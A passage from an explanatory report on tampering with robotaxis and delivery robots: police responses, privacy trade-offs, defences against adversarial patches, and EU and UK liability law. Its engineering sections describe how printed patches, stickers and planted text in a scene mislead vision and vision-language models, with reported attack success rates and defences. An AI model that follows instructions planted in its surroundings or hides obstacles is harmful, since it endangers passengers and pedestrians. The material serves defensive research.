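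Police estimated that 10 to 15 people had surrounded the car. KTVU's *Waymo vandalism in San Francisco Chinatown pinned on teen, charges forthcoming* reports that police appeared to have made no other arrests, but Slashdot's *San Francisco Police Make Arrest In Waymo Chinatown Arson Case* reports that they had already arrested a man on 27 February in connection with several vehicle fires, including the one in Chinatown. By the end of March, these reports had linked only two suspects to the attack, despite several videos of it.

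At least five Waymos burned in downtown Los Angeles in June 2025 during protests against immigration raids (Fox 11, *Waymo cars set on fire as Los Angeles immigration raids protests continue*, 2025). District Attorney Nathan Hochman warned people who had not been arrested immediately that there was "a tremendous amount of video", much of it on social media, and that his office would track them down (Fox 11, *Los Angeles immigration raids protests*, 2025). By 17 June his office had charged 30 people (Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, *District Attorney Hochman Announces Additional Charges Filed in Connection to Immigration Protests*, 2025). That total includes people charged with other crimes during the protests, such as looting and assaulting police, so it doesn't show how many of the people who burned the Waymos were charged.

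Courts imposed heavy sentences for some of the violence. One man received 37 months in federal prison and was ordered to pay $253,415 for throwing rocks and burning debris at highway patrol officers on 8 June (Justice Department, 2026). But he had attacked people, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone would get for burning an empty car.

Waymo has also sued two people itself, in 2024, over attacks on its cars in San Francisco. The Independent reports that one of them had pleaded not guilty to criminal vandalism charges over the same incidents and was in custody. A civil suit lets the company act when prosecutors will not, and it requires less proof than a criminal case. Waymo could try one in the Denver case, which prosecutors have treated as a civil matter, but it would first need to know whom to sue. It might also recover very little, since many people who attack cars could not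 pay for a damaged sensor.

These accounts end with an arrest, a charge or a plea, so they can't be used to calculate a conviction rate. They also come from news reports and official announcements, which are more likely to cover dramatic attacks and successful arrests. A reliable rate would require Waymo to publish every attack it records and police to publish the outcome of each report.

Waymo says attacks on riders are rare, but even a low rate per trip could leave police with many cases. The company completed 15 million trips in 2025, according to Hoodline (2026). If one trip in 100,000 involved an attack, there would have been 150 attacks that year.

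### When video is not enough

In January 2026 a burglar took clothes from a yoga studio in San Francisco and left in a Waymo. The car had 29 cameras, and the ride was linked to a customer account. Detective Tim Faye said he would have expected this to make his case easier to solve. But nearly six months later police had not arrested or publicly identified anyone, according to TechSpot's *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* (2026).

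By the time police served a search warrant in April, Waymo no longer had the video from inside the car. It still had the exterior video, but with faces blurred for privacy. The account did not lead police to a suspect, and TechSpot notes that people can open such accounts with stolen payment details or prepaid phones. The cameras had probably recorded what police needed, and a faster request might have saved the interior video. Waymo has not said publicly how long it keeps such recordings.

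In May 2026, two people attacked a Waymo in San Francisco's Marina District for about ten minutes and shattered the windscreen while a passenger sat in the front. He couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that Waymo later refused to give him the video of the attack because he had no proper legal justification for requesting it.

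Police classified the attack as "malicious mischief". According to Barmann, the police could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges. The passenger, who had feared for his life, therefore depended on Waymo's willingness to pursue a property case. Waymo may have good reasons not to pursue a minor case, such as the cost of staff time, but those reasons are unrelated to the danger to the passenger.

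Riders who commit crimes are much easier to catch if police can reach the car while the riders are still inside. In Los Angeles in 2025, police stopped a Waymo carrying a robbery suspect by turning on their emergency lights. In September 2026, Waymo alerted San Francisco police to a firearm in one of its cars, and officers stopped the car and arrested two juveniles with a loaded rifle (*Waymo Alerts San Francisco Police to Armed Juveniles Riding in Driverless Vehicle*, 2026). Someone who smashes a windscreen from the pavement is harder to catch because they can be several streets away before police arrive.

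### Stopping a car with a cone

In the summer of 2023, activists from a group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars in San Francisco. The software could not handle a cone there, so the car stopped until somebody removed it. The activists objected to a plan to let Waymo and its rival Cruise expand in the city. They posted videos of the stopped cars and encouraged others to copy them. California's regulators approved the expansion that August.

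Waymo called the cone protest vandalism and said it would report interference to the police, but the campaign led to few charges, if any. A cone leaves no mark on the car, and the person who put it there can walk away in seconds. Police would have had to spend time identifying someone who had delayed a car for perhaps a few minutes, and prosecutors would have had no repair bill to show a court. The harm fell partly on other road users, who might not know why the car in front had stopped.

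The man San Francisco prosecutors charged in 2025 with four counts of vandalism had allegedly dived on to a Waymo's bonnet and then put a cone on its sensors. His case therefore doesn't show that prosecutors would act against someone who only used a cone. In March 2026, Hoodline still listed cones on sensors among the everyday problems that had not led to any policy change.

The activists of 2023 and the man in Denver seem to have had different aims, but both relied on the car's caution. Waymo could make its cars stop less readily for cones, though a car that ignored cones might drive into roadworks.

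### Delivery robots

A delivery robot is an easier target than a car because one person can tip it over, block it or carry it away. It also moves at walking pace among pedestrians and has no passenger to call for help.

A robot's cameras can still help the police. In Los Angeles in 2023, people tried to steal a Serve Robotics food-delivery robot, and the company gave police the robot's video of the attempt. The news site 404 Media, which obtained emails about the case, reported that police made arrests. Video evidence is well suited to theft cases because the robot is valuable and stealing it is clearly a crime. Someone who kicks a robot without breaking it is in much the same legal position as the man with the eggs, and a company that makes little profit on each delivery may not think the case is worth an employee's time.

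### What operators can do without changing the AI

An operator can keep its machines away from trouble, as Waymo did in June 2025 when it removed its cars from downtown Los Angeles but kept operating in the rest of the area. Fortune (2025) reports that no riders or employees were harmed and that passengers had left the cars before people vandalised them. Withdrawing cars protects them for as long as they stay away, but Waymo acted only after people had begun setting cars on fire.

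Trouble is easier to predict at some events, such as those with fireworks. The Chinatown crowd attacked on a Saturday night during a festival with fireworks. On 4 July 2026, Waymos in San Francisco drove over lit fireworks and blocked streets near the display, according to Barmann. A company could keep its cars out of such areas for an evening and lose little. Avoiding a whole neighbourhood because of repeated vandalism would be harder to defend, since it would punish residents for what a few people did and reward anyone who wanted the cars gone.

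Waymo's remote staff can speak to passengers during an attack, but this may not get them out of danger. After a passenger named Fulop complained about being trapped, a Waymo spokeswoman said staff had stayed on the phone with the riders throughout. Hoodline quotes Fulop's reply: "This can’t be the policy to be trapped there." A human driver could have sounded the horn or looked for a way out. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* argues that people often overlook such social aspects of driving, which matter a great deal to self-driving cars.

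Staff could also tell the attacker through an outside loudspeaker that the car is recording and that police are on their way. This might work on a teenager showing off to friends, but it might equally amuse him, and someone in a rage probably wouldn't listen. An alarm has the same weakness. City residents are also used to ignoring car alarms and may resent one that goes off at night. None of the accounts of these incidents measures whether a voice or an alarm shortened an attack.

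Quick recovery reduces the loss from attacks even if it doesn't prevent any. A cleaning crew based near downtown Denver could return an egged car to service the same evening, and a worker on a bicycle could remove a cone sooner than one driving across the city. If a company cuts a blocked car's wait for help from 30 minutes to 10, the car loses two-thirds less time. The company can also measure the result from its own records, which it can't easily do with deterrence.

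### Using the fleet to inspect signs

If a robotaxi company reports the mapped signs that its cars fail to recognise, some reports will be false alarms, because parked trucks and overgrown branches can hide intact signs. Comparing several passes can reduce these. If something hides an intact sign on 1% of passes, and the causes are independent, three cars in a row would miss it only once in a million times. The causes often won't be independent, since one truck may stay parked for an hour, so comparing passes from different times of day would help.

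False signs are harder to check, because they can look like a road crew's temporary ones. If cities gave operators a daily list of temporary signs, a car's report of an unlisted one would be worth investigating. The list would omit some signs put up after a burst water main or a crash, so the car should still stop at an unlisted sign while somebody checks.

Inspecting signs protects later cars better than the first, which has to cope with the altered sign on its own. It could still prevent many errors at a busy junction, and it would help human drivers whenever a sign was missing. An adversarial pattern that fools every car in the fleet should be easier to find than one that works only occasionally, because it would produce a consistent series of misses.

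### Winning public consent

People have attacked Waymos for different reasons, and better relations with the public would affect only some of those reasons. Time (2025) cites a report that protesters in Los Angeles damaged the cars partly to obstruct traffic. A driverless car is a convenient obstacle whatever people think of the company.

Other grievances concern the service itself. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, complained to the state that Waymos had brought traffic to a standstill on 4 July, and wanted the company to "prove it before you deploy it". Before the Denver launch, Westword (2025) reported concern among the city's thousands of rideshare drivers and quoted a state legislator who thought the cars raised serious questions about safety and accountability. The drivers had reason to worry about their income, because one research firm found in June 2025 that Waymo's share of the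 San Francisco market had passed Lyft's.

A company can address complaints about blocked streets by keeping its cars out of the way at major events and by giving cities a phone number that someone answers. It can do much less for a driver who expects to lose work, short of operating fewer cars. There is no good measurement of how much either approach reduces attacks, so the best reason to resolve the complaints about blocked streets is to keep the streets clear.

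### The privacy cost of better evidence

The burglary would have been easier to solve if Waymo had kept the interior video for longer and had not blurred faces in the exterior video. But the cars would then have stored recognisable images of everyone they passed. Nearly all of these people had done nothing wrong and, unlike riders, had not agreed to Waymo's terms or chosen to get into a car they knew had cameras.

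Waymo says it checks that police requests are legally valid, may challenge or narrow them to protect riders, and does not use facial recognition. These policies make some offenders harder to find, but they limit what a future government or a careless employee could do with the recordings. They can also serve the company's interests, as when it withheld video from a passenger who was in the car during the attack.

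Video can expose riders to consequences beyond the original complaint. In July 2026, police in San Mateo, California, detained two 15-year-olds who they said had been drinking and shooting water beads from a Waymo, according to ABC News' *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (2026). According to the website of the law firm JNY Law, officers thought someone was firing a gun from a moving vehicle, and they drew stun guns and sent in a police dog. The gun was a toy, but after reviewing the interior video, investigators referred an allegation of underage drinking to prosecutors.

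Operators could preserve evidence of attacks without keeping all their footage. A car can detect when something has struck it or when it can't move, so it could save the few minutes around that event in full and delete or blur the rest on the usual schedule. If 4,500 cars each drove ten hours a day, and there were ten attacks a day across the fleet, each lasting ten minutes, the attacks would take up less than two of the 45,000 hours recorded, or about 0.004%. Access to the saved video could still require a court order, and a passenger caught in the attack could have a right to request it.

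Saved clips would have helped the passenger in the Marina more than the police in Denver, who already have video of the man and his car. The burglar would still have gone unnoticed under this system, because he rode in the Waymo without doing anything to it.

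## How far can engineering protect the machine?

Video that identifies an attacker later does not help a robotaxi as it approaches an altered sign, so the car depends on its engineering. Several kinds of hardening have sharply lowered attackers' success rates in tests, but most of them reduce accuracy, speed or convenience, and none protects against everything a stranger can do in the street.

### Training on attacked examples

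Recognition software learns from labelled pictures, which normally include no adversarial patterns, so adversarial training adds some. At each step, a program finds the changes to a picture that would cause the worst errors, makes them, and adjusts the recognition software to label the altered picture correctly.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, used this method to protect software that finds people in pictures. They strongly altered small areas of each object where the software was most sensitive, and added a very faint pattern across the whole picture. They then tested the software against printed patches and patterned clothing, designing each attack with full knowledge of the defence. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the software misses people or reports people who aren't there.

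| Training | No attack | Printed patch | Bold clothing pattern | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint changes only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Strong and faint changes | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The no-attack scores are for the photographs in the patch test, while the clothing tests used computer-generated figures. The protection lowered the score on unaltered photographs by less than one point, and training took about as much computing as usual. Ten other defences, most of which try to filter out suspicious areas or signals, scored no more than 6 against either kind of clothing.

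The main weakness is that training on one kind of attack may give little protection against another. When Li and colleagues trained the software on patches alone, it scored only 1.6 against the bold clothing, and larger training patches didn't solve the problem. Results also varied between detectors, and one scored only 26 against the camouflage even with the full method. Nobody can train on every pattern a future attacker might invent. The tests also involved people rather than road signs. Even at the best scores under attack, a car relying on its cameras alone would miss too many pedestrians.

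### Finding and covering the patch

Another approach uses a filter to find and cover any patch in the picture before it reaches the recognition software. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine such defences on 11 detectors, using patches designed to hide people. Average precision rose from about 31 with no defence to about 77 with the best one, which took less than a tenth of a second per picture.

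Many of these defences did much worse when the researchers designed patches to get past them. One called PAD held up well, but it needed about 30 seconds per picture, long enough for a car at 30 mph to travel 400 metres. In tests with printed patches, PAD also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the picture, which is the error the attacker wants.

Simpler filters can give almost no protection. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) covers robot arms whose software turns pictures and commands directly into movements. The attacks succeeded roughly 70% to 90% of the time when the pictures were compressed or blurred, about as often as with no defence. On a real arm, a printed patch 18 centimetres wide cut the arm's success rate at one task from 72% to 12%.

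### A guarantee against one patch

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a certain size can change the software's answer for a particular picture. The best-known method, PatchCleanser (2022), covers part of the picture with a blank square, runs the recognition software, and repeats this with the square in other positions.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied the method to pictures of German road signs. Their attacker could place one square patch anywhere, covering 2.4% of the picture. If a stop sign 75 centimetres wide filled the picture, that would be a sticker about 12 centimetres across. In the smaller of their two versions, the picture was 32 pixels wide, the patch was 5 pixels wide, and the masks stood 5 pixels apart in a grid of six by six. To be certain that at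 least one mask covers the whole patch, the masks need to be large enough:

- mask width = patch width + spacing − 1 = 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 pixels

The software can read the picture through each of the 36 masks alone and through each of the 630 possible pairs, a total of 666 readings. Suppose that all 666 readings of a clean picture give the correct label, "stop". The proof then runs as follows:

1. An attacker adds a patch. One of the masks, A, covers it completely, so the picture with A in place is identical to the clean picture with A in place. The software reads "stop", and still does so when any second mask joins A.
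2. Another mask, B, may leave the patch visible and produce a false label. But when A joins B, the patch disappears and the label returns to "stop". A false label therefore cannot survive every possible second mask.
3. If all 36 single-mask readings agree, the defence returns that label, which must be "stop" because A's reading is one of them. If they disagree, it returns a minority label only when that label survives every second mask, and otherwise returns the majority label. If "stop" is in the minority, A's reading passes this test. If "stop" is in the majority, no false label can pass the test and replace it.

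The proof doesn't depend on what the attacker prints on the patch, so knowing about the defence doesn't help the attacker.

The guarantee covers only pictures that pass all 666 readings, and road signs often fail because one mask can hide the digit that distinguishes a 30 limit from an 80. With ordinary training, Saxena and colleagues could certify at most 4.8% of their test pictures. After they trained the software on masked pictures, the figure rose to 60.0%.

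The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered signs. The defended software read 93.7% of them correctly, compared with 99.2% for ordinary software, so it made about eight times as many mistakes. When the researchers added patches designed to fool the software without its defence, the defended version read 85.7% of signs correctly and the ordinary one 76.6%. On those figures, the defence would reduce the total number of misread signs only if attackers had altered more than about 38% of all signs.

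A car could avoid most of this loss by reading signs with ordinary software and using the masked readings as a check, but it would still need far more computing. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) report in *PatchCURE* that strong certified defences typically need 10 to 100 times as much computing as undefended software. They designed faster versions by limiting how much of the picture each early stage of the software can use, so that a patch corrupts only part of the information. The fastest version ran about as quickly as undefended software but certified fewer pictures than the slow ones.

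Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) use one round of masks instead of two in *CertMask*. With a patch covering 2% of the picture, they report certifying 75.5% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. Their published proofs show that enough masks cover the patch, but not that the final vote then gives the right answer. If readings disagree, their rule looks for a label that appears exactly six times, the number of masks that fully cover the patch. If a mask that covers only part of the patch also disables it, the correct label could appear seven times and lose to a false majority.

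A further difficulty on the road is that any picture a car takes may already contain a patch, while PatchCleanser's certificate starts from a clean picture. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses up to four masks at once to certify pictures that may already contain a patch. Among 224-pixel-wide ImageNet pictures on which a patch had fooled the basic software, the method returned a correct, certified label for 35.1% when the patch was 16 pixels wide and 24.8% when it was 32. Checking ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds each, during which a car at 30 mph would travel more than 30 metres.

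These guarantees apply to a single patch of limited size, but Eykholt and colleagues fooled their software in 2017 with several stickers on one sign. Zhou and colleagues found that two earlier certified methods could not certify any picture against two patches 48 pixels wide or larger. The defences must also work in detectors, which have to find a sign or person before labelling it. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, the better of two certified defences scored 69 against a single patch, while the best uncertified filter scored 87.

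### Comparing sensors, maps and moments

A car can also compare data from different sensors. A life-size photograph of a pedestrian may fool a camera, but lidar would show a flat sheet. Radar can detect a truck that glare has hidden from the cameras. A robot arm can make a similar comparison. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a defence that compares the arm's position in the camera image with the position measured by the sensors in its joints. One of the test attacks added a second, phantom arm to the scene.

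The benefit of multiple checks depends on whether an attack that fools one also tends to fool the others. Suppose a car makes three independent checks and an attack fools each of them 10% of the time. All three will fail in 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of attacks. But if half the attacks that fool one check also fool the next, all three will fail in 10% × 50% × 50% = 2.5% of attacks, 25 times as many. Three cameras that run the same software would probably be closer to the second case, or worse. Heavy rain can also affect both cameras and lidar at once.

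Engineers must also decide what the car does when its sources disagree. If it brakes whenever any of the three reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool all three to hide a real obstacle but only one to fake an obstacle. The table shows the attacker's chance of success under three rules, again assuming independent checks that each fail 10% of the time.

| The car accepts that an obstacle exists if | Hiding a real obstacle | Faking an obstacle |
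|---|---|---|
| Any one check reports it | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| At least two checks report it | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three checks report it | 27.1% | 0.1% |

The first rule suits pedestrians, because hitting one is usually worse than braking unnecessarily. Unnecessary braking is more dangerous on a fast road with traffic close behind, so a car might use different rules in different places.

None of this helps much with a sticker on a stop sign, since lidar and radar can't read the sign's face. Lidar can get some evidence from the octagonal shape, and a stored map gives more. But the map helps only if the car knows where it is. Feng and colleagues point out that false satellite-navigation signals can disrupt positioning, so the car should also check its location against buildings and other fixed objects.

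A car can also check whether its reading of a sign stays consistent over time. Real signs don't change from "stop" to a speed limit as a car approaches, so a label that keeps changing is a warning. A car could also wait until it has recognised a sign more than once before storing it. Against an attack with a 50% chance of success on each of three stretches of road, requiring two recognitions instead of one cuts the success rate of false signs from 87.5% to 50%, but makes attacks that hide real signs four times as likely to succeed.

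A road authority could give cars a more reliable source by publishing its signs as digitally signed data. The authority would use a secret key to create a code for each record, and a car would use a matching public key to check that the record came from the authority and that nobody had changed it. Putting a sticker on the metal sign would not alter the signed record. However, an authentic record can be wrong if it omits a new or temporary sign, so cars would still have to read the signs in front of them.

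### Separating text from orders

A machine that runs on a vision-language model can't ignore all writing. A delivery robot should respond to a notice that the pavement is closed, but not to a note telling it to drive into the road. Its designers can tell the model to treat text in the scene as information about the surroundings and to take orders only from the operator. But the model processes the picture and the operator's command together, so this rule doesn't reliably separate them.

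Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences on their fruit-sorting task with the same 20 misleading notes. The table gives the share of trials in which the model chose the attacker's intended action.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore instructions in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Asking the model to check its plan in a separate session | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
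| Covering all detected text before the model receives the picture | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first defence adds only a few words to the model's instructions, but it wasn't reliable. When the operator's command spelled out the sorting rule, GPT-4o still obeyed two of the notes every time. One claimed that the correct basket was out of use, and the other told the robot not to use it. A weakness of the second defence is that the checker receives the same picture, with the note still in it.

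Covering the text stopped every attack in 5,400 trials, and none of the defences harmed performance when the note was a harmless greeting. But the robot was sorting plastic fruit, which required no reading. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that the defences could cause problems for robots that have to read warehouse shelves or medicine labels.

*Devil in the Lens*, a July 2026 study of smart glasses by Li, Wang and colleagues, describes a more selective filter. One program finds the text in a picture, and a language model scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a malicious instruction. The filter blurs anything that scores above 0.7 and leaves the rest readable. The researchers placed printed text in view of the glasses and tested the filter with 12 vision-language models on the resulting photographs.

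Without the filter, the text misled the largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B, every time on three tasks. With the filter, the attacks succeeded 15.3% of the time when the model described a scene, 11.5% when it gave directions to an exit, and 15.3% when it judged whether it was safe to walk near stairs. On the stairs task, the filter cut the attacks' success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 88.4% to 7.6%. These are results for single tasks, and the researchers' summary gives a lower figure of up to 60% for undefended models in real-world settings.

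Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that each rate comes from only 26 trials. A rate of 15.3% would then mean four successful attacks, which is still a high rate when the user can't see the stairs. Li and colleagues describe the filter as a prototype and acknowledge that it could remove useful information. An attacker could also look for wording that the scoring model rates as harmless. The researchers showed that an attacker can hide text from people by using a foreign language or ink visible only under ultraviolet light, so a human companion may not notice the attack either.

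The machine can also have limits that no text can change. Feng and colleagues argue that checking a model's words isn't enough, because an order with no harmful language in it can still cause a dangerous movement. They recommend checking each proposed action against physical limits while the machine is running. For example, a separate controller could allow a delivery robot to move forward only if it can stop before the nearest obstacle:

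- stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared needs 0.75 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes respond. If its distance sensor detects an obstacle within that range, the controller applies the brakes regardless of the language model's commands. Such a controller could have blocked the dangerous commands that GPT-4o produced in the small-vehicle tests by Burbano and colleagues.

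Physical limits give less protection when the wrong action is within those limits too. Putting a banana in the wrong basket is as safe as putting it in the right one, and a robot may go to the wrong address without breaking a speed limit. For these cases, designers can restrict what the model can decide. A delivery robot's model might be able to wait, continue on the planned route or call for help, but not change the address.

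### When should the machine stop?

Even with these checks, a machine will sometimes have unreliable information, and designers must decide what it should do then. Stopping is often the safest choice, as it is for a train, but if a car stops whenever its information is in doubt, people can easily stop it on purpose. The activists who put cones on cars' bonnets in San Francisco needed to know nothing else about the software.

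False alarms make the problem harder. Suppose each of Waymo's 4,488 cars reads 1,000 signs a day, and a tampering check wrongly flags one sign in 1,000. The fleet would have about 4,500 false alarms a day. If its cars also encountered altered signs ten times that day, more than 99% of the alarms would be false. Stopping for every alarm would cause far more disruption than the attackers, and some stops could cause crashes. Even when an alarm is correct, stopping can leave the car in the path of fast traffic or trap a passenger with an attacker.

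The response can instead depend on which information is in doubt. If the map shows a stop sign that the cameras can't find, the car can stop at the line and then continue when the way is clear. If the map is out of date, this delays the car by a few seconds. If the cameras report an unexpected stop sign in the middle of a fast road, the car can begin to slow gently while it checks for other evidence, such as a junction or a road crew. If it loses most of its sensors, it will almost always have to stop, preferably at the side of the road.

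A remote operator is useful because people and software tend to make different mistakes. Someone looking at the camera feed would usually recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it, or a cone that a prankster has left on the bonnet. But a shared flaw could stop many cars at once. If 50 cars called five operators together, and each call took three minutes, the last cars would wait 27 minutes for an answer. A company that relies on remote help therefore needs enough operators to handle a surge in calls, or cars that can move out of the way while they wait.

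### Attacks that hardening cannot stop

Better recognition software can't detect a stop sign that somebody has taken away. A correct map solves this problem, but on an unmapped road, or where the sign is newer than the map, the car has to rely on other evidence. It could look for a painted stop line, or approach every junction with a poor view slowly enough to stop. Slowing down would prevent some crashes, but it would also delay cars at thousands of junctions where no sign was missing.

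Engineering is even less help against a physical blockade. A car that recognises a person standing in front of it should still not drive into them. If people also stand behind it, or park a car there, even perfect sensors won't get it out, and somebody has to come and move the people or the obstacle. A larger delivery robot is harder to tip over, but it also takes up more of the pavement and could hurt someone if it fell.

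Attackers who adapt are a more lasting problem, because they learn from each defence what to avoid. They can rent a car with the same software and test patterns on a quiet road, where the company may never notice. If the company makes its sign reader more reliable, they can try planted text or a bright light instead. A certified defence is guaranteed to work only against the attacks its proof covers.

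Still, a defence that a university research team could defeat can be useful against casual tampering. If an attacker has to study the software for months to get past it, most people who want to interfere with a robotaxi will do something easier, such as throwing eggs. This protection can disappear if someone publishes a pattern that works, because the next attacker only has to print it.

### Repairing a whole fleet at once

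The company can change all its cars without finding the person responsible. A conviction affects one offender and perhaps some people who hear about it, but a software update can make the trick fail for everyone, including people the police will never identify and people abroad who share the design.

Once a company confirms that somebody has altered a stop sign, it can, as a first repair, mark the junction on the fleet's map so that every car stops there whatever its cameras detect. This could take minutes and doesn't require new recognition software. The change protects only that junction, but it gives engineers time to reproduce the error, train the software on similar patterns and check that it still reads ordinary signs.

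Retraining doesn't always work. Zheng and colleagues retrained several patch filters on a larger and more varied collection of patches. Against one pattern not in the collection, one filter's score rose from 4 to 71, which suggests that a repair can also protect against patterns engineers haven't seen. Another filter's score rose only from 18 to 22. A company therefore has to test each repair before relying on it, and may need to keep its cars away from some roads in the meantime, as Waymo did when it had no fix for closed freeway lanes.

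A software update can spread a mistake as quickly as a repair. An update that makes cars less sensitive to strange patterns on signs might also make them miss signs with snow on them. Companies can reduce this risk by testing an update in simulation, then on a few dozen cars, before sending it to thousands. They also have to protect the update channel, because a hacker who took control of it could do more damage than someone putting stickers on signs.

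The company also has to learn about the trick before it can fix the flaw. A car that stops for a fake sign may look to its operator like a car obeying a real one. Other makers' cars might have the same flaw, particularly if they use software from the same supplier, but they won't receive the update. Unless the first company shares what it has found, each of the others may have to discover the flaw itself.

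## Who must pay when a tampered machine causes harm?

The person who put up a misleading sticker ought to pay for the harm it causes, but police seldom find that person, and few vandals could afford to compensate someone with serious injuries. Household insurance usually excludes deliberate harm. The victim therefore bears the loss unless the law makes an insurer, the vehicle's operator or its maker pay. A company that has to pay for the crashes a flaw causes has more reason to look for the flaw and repair it quickly.

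Suppose a shared flaw leads to five crashes a year that cost $1 million each, and a fix would cost $2 million a year. A company that must pay for all the crashes saves $3 million a year by fixing the flaw. If it must pay only 30% of the losses, the crashes cost it $1.5 million a year, so leaving the flaw alone is cheaper. If it pays nothing, only regulators and the fear of bad publicity give it a reason to act.

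### The new European rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for the harm their defective products cause, even if they were not careless. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products.

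Member states have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December. A law firm's survey from late summer found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and that five countries, including Spain, had made no known progress (Reed Smith, 2026, *EU Product Liability Directive*). The German parliament scheduled a vote on its bill for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the new German rules apply from 9 December. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself.

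The directive treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A digital service that a product needs in order to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, counts as one of its components, so a robotaxi's map service probably would too. A company that builds vehicles for its own use is also a manufacturer, so a robotaxi company that builds its own cars can be liable even if it never sells one.

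Under the European Union's directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, any cybersecurity rules that affect safety, and any recalls. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, so a company could not protect itself with a notice that its cars may misread altered signs. According to the directive's preamble, a court should also be able to find a product defective because it comes from the same production series as one already proven defective. If one victim proved that a fleet had a shared flaw, later victims would have an easier case.

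Under the rule that matters most for tampering, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The manufacturer may try to recover the money from that person, but it bears the risk that nobody finds them.

This rule applies only if the vehicle was defective, and the directive doesn't specify how well the public may expect a vehicle to resist deliberate deception. If a few cheap stickers can make a car run a stop sign that is on its map, the car would probably be defective. If an expert spent months designing a pattern to defeat a well-protected car, the company would have a much better defence. Evidence that a rival's car resisted the same pattern would help the victim, but a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

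Victims also get help proving their case. Once a victim presents a plausible claim, the company must disclose relevant records. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity would still make the case excessively difficult to prove, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The victim doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

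Manufacturers can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after the product left the factory. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software they still control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. They can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so being unaware of published research doesn't excuse a company. Research on adversarial signs has been published since at least 2017, though a company might still use the defence if the attack was of an entirely new kind. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

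Compensation covers death, injury and damage to private property. It doesn't cover the defective vehicle itself, property used only for work, or purely financial losses. A traveller who misses a flight because a traffic cone stopped their robotaxi therefore has no claim under the directive.

National law governs claims that an operator was careless, for example because it ignored reports of an altered sign. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make claims based on fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members were still split in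 October over whether to bring such rules back.

### Britain's insurer pays first

The UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* requires the insurer to compensate anyone who is hurt when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, so victims don't need to sue a technology company. The same applies if the vehicle only partly caused the accident, so the insurer can't refuse to pay because a vandal was also to blame. It can then claim the money back from anyone else who is liable to the victim, such as the vandal or the manufacturer.

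Lawyers give different accounts of what the victim has to prove. *The road ahead*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, refers to proving that the automated vehicle was "at fault", while the Law Commissions write that victims need not prove that anyone was at fault. The Act refers only to causing the accident, which supports the Law Commissions. The difference could matter if somebody had removed a stop sign, because a car might then cause a collision while driving as carefully as any human could.

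The insurer's liability has been in force since April 2021, but the Act as originally passed covers only vehicles that the transport secretary has listed as able to drive themselves safely. Britain had no large-scale deployments of such vehicles in June 2026, so the scheme is still largely untested.

The scheme could encourage hardening through insurance premiums. An insurer that keeps paying for crashes involving one model can raise the premium for that model, and it can afford an investigation that a single victim could not. But if successful attacks are rare, insurers will have few claims to help them identify which cars are easy to fool.

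Insurers may also find it harder to recover money from a manufacturer in Britain than under the new EU rules. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets a manufacturer escape strict liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when it supplied the product. If researchers discovered the defect a month later and the manufacturer did nothing, the insurer would probably have to prove negligence instead.

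### American law on other people's crimes

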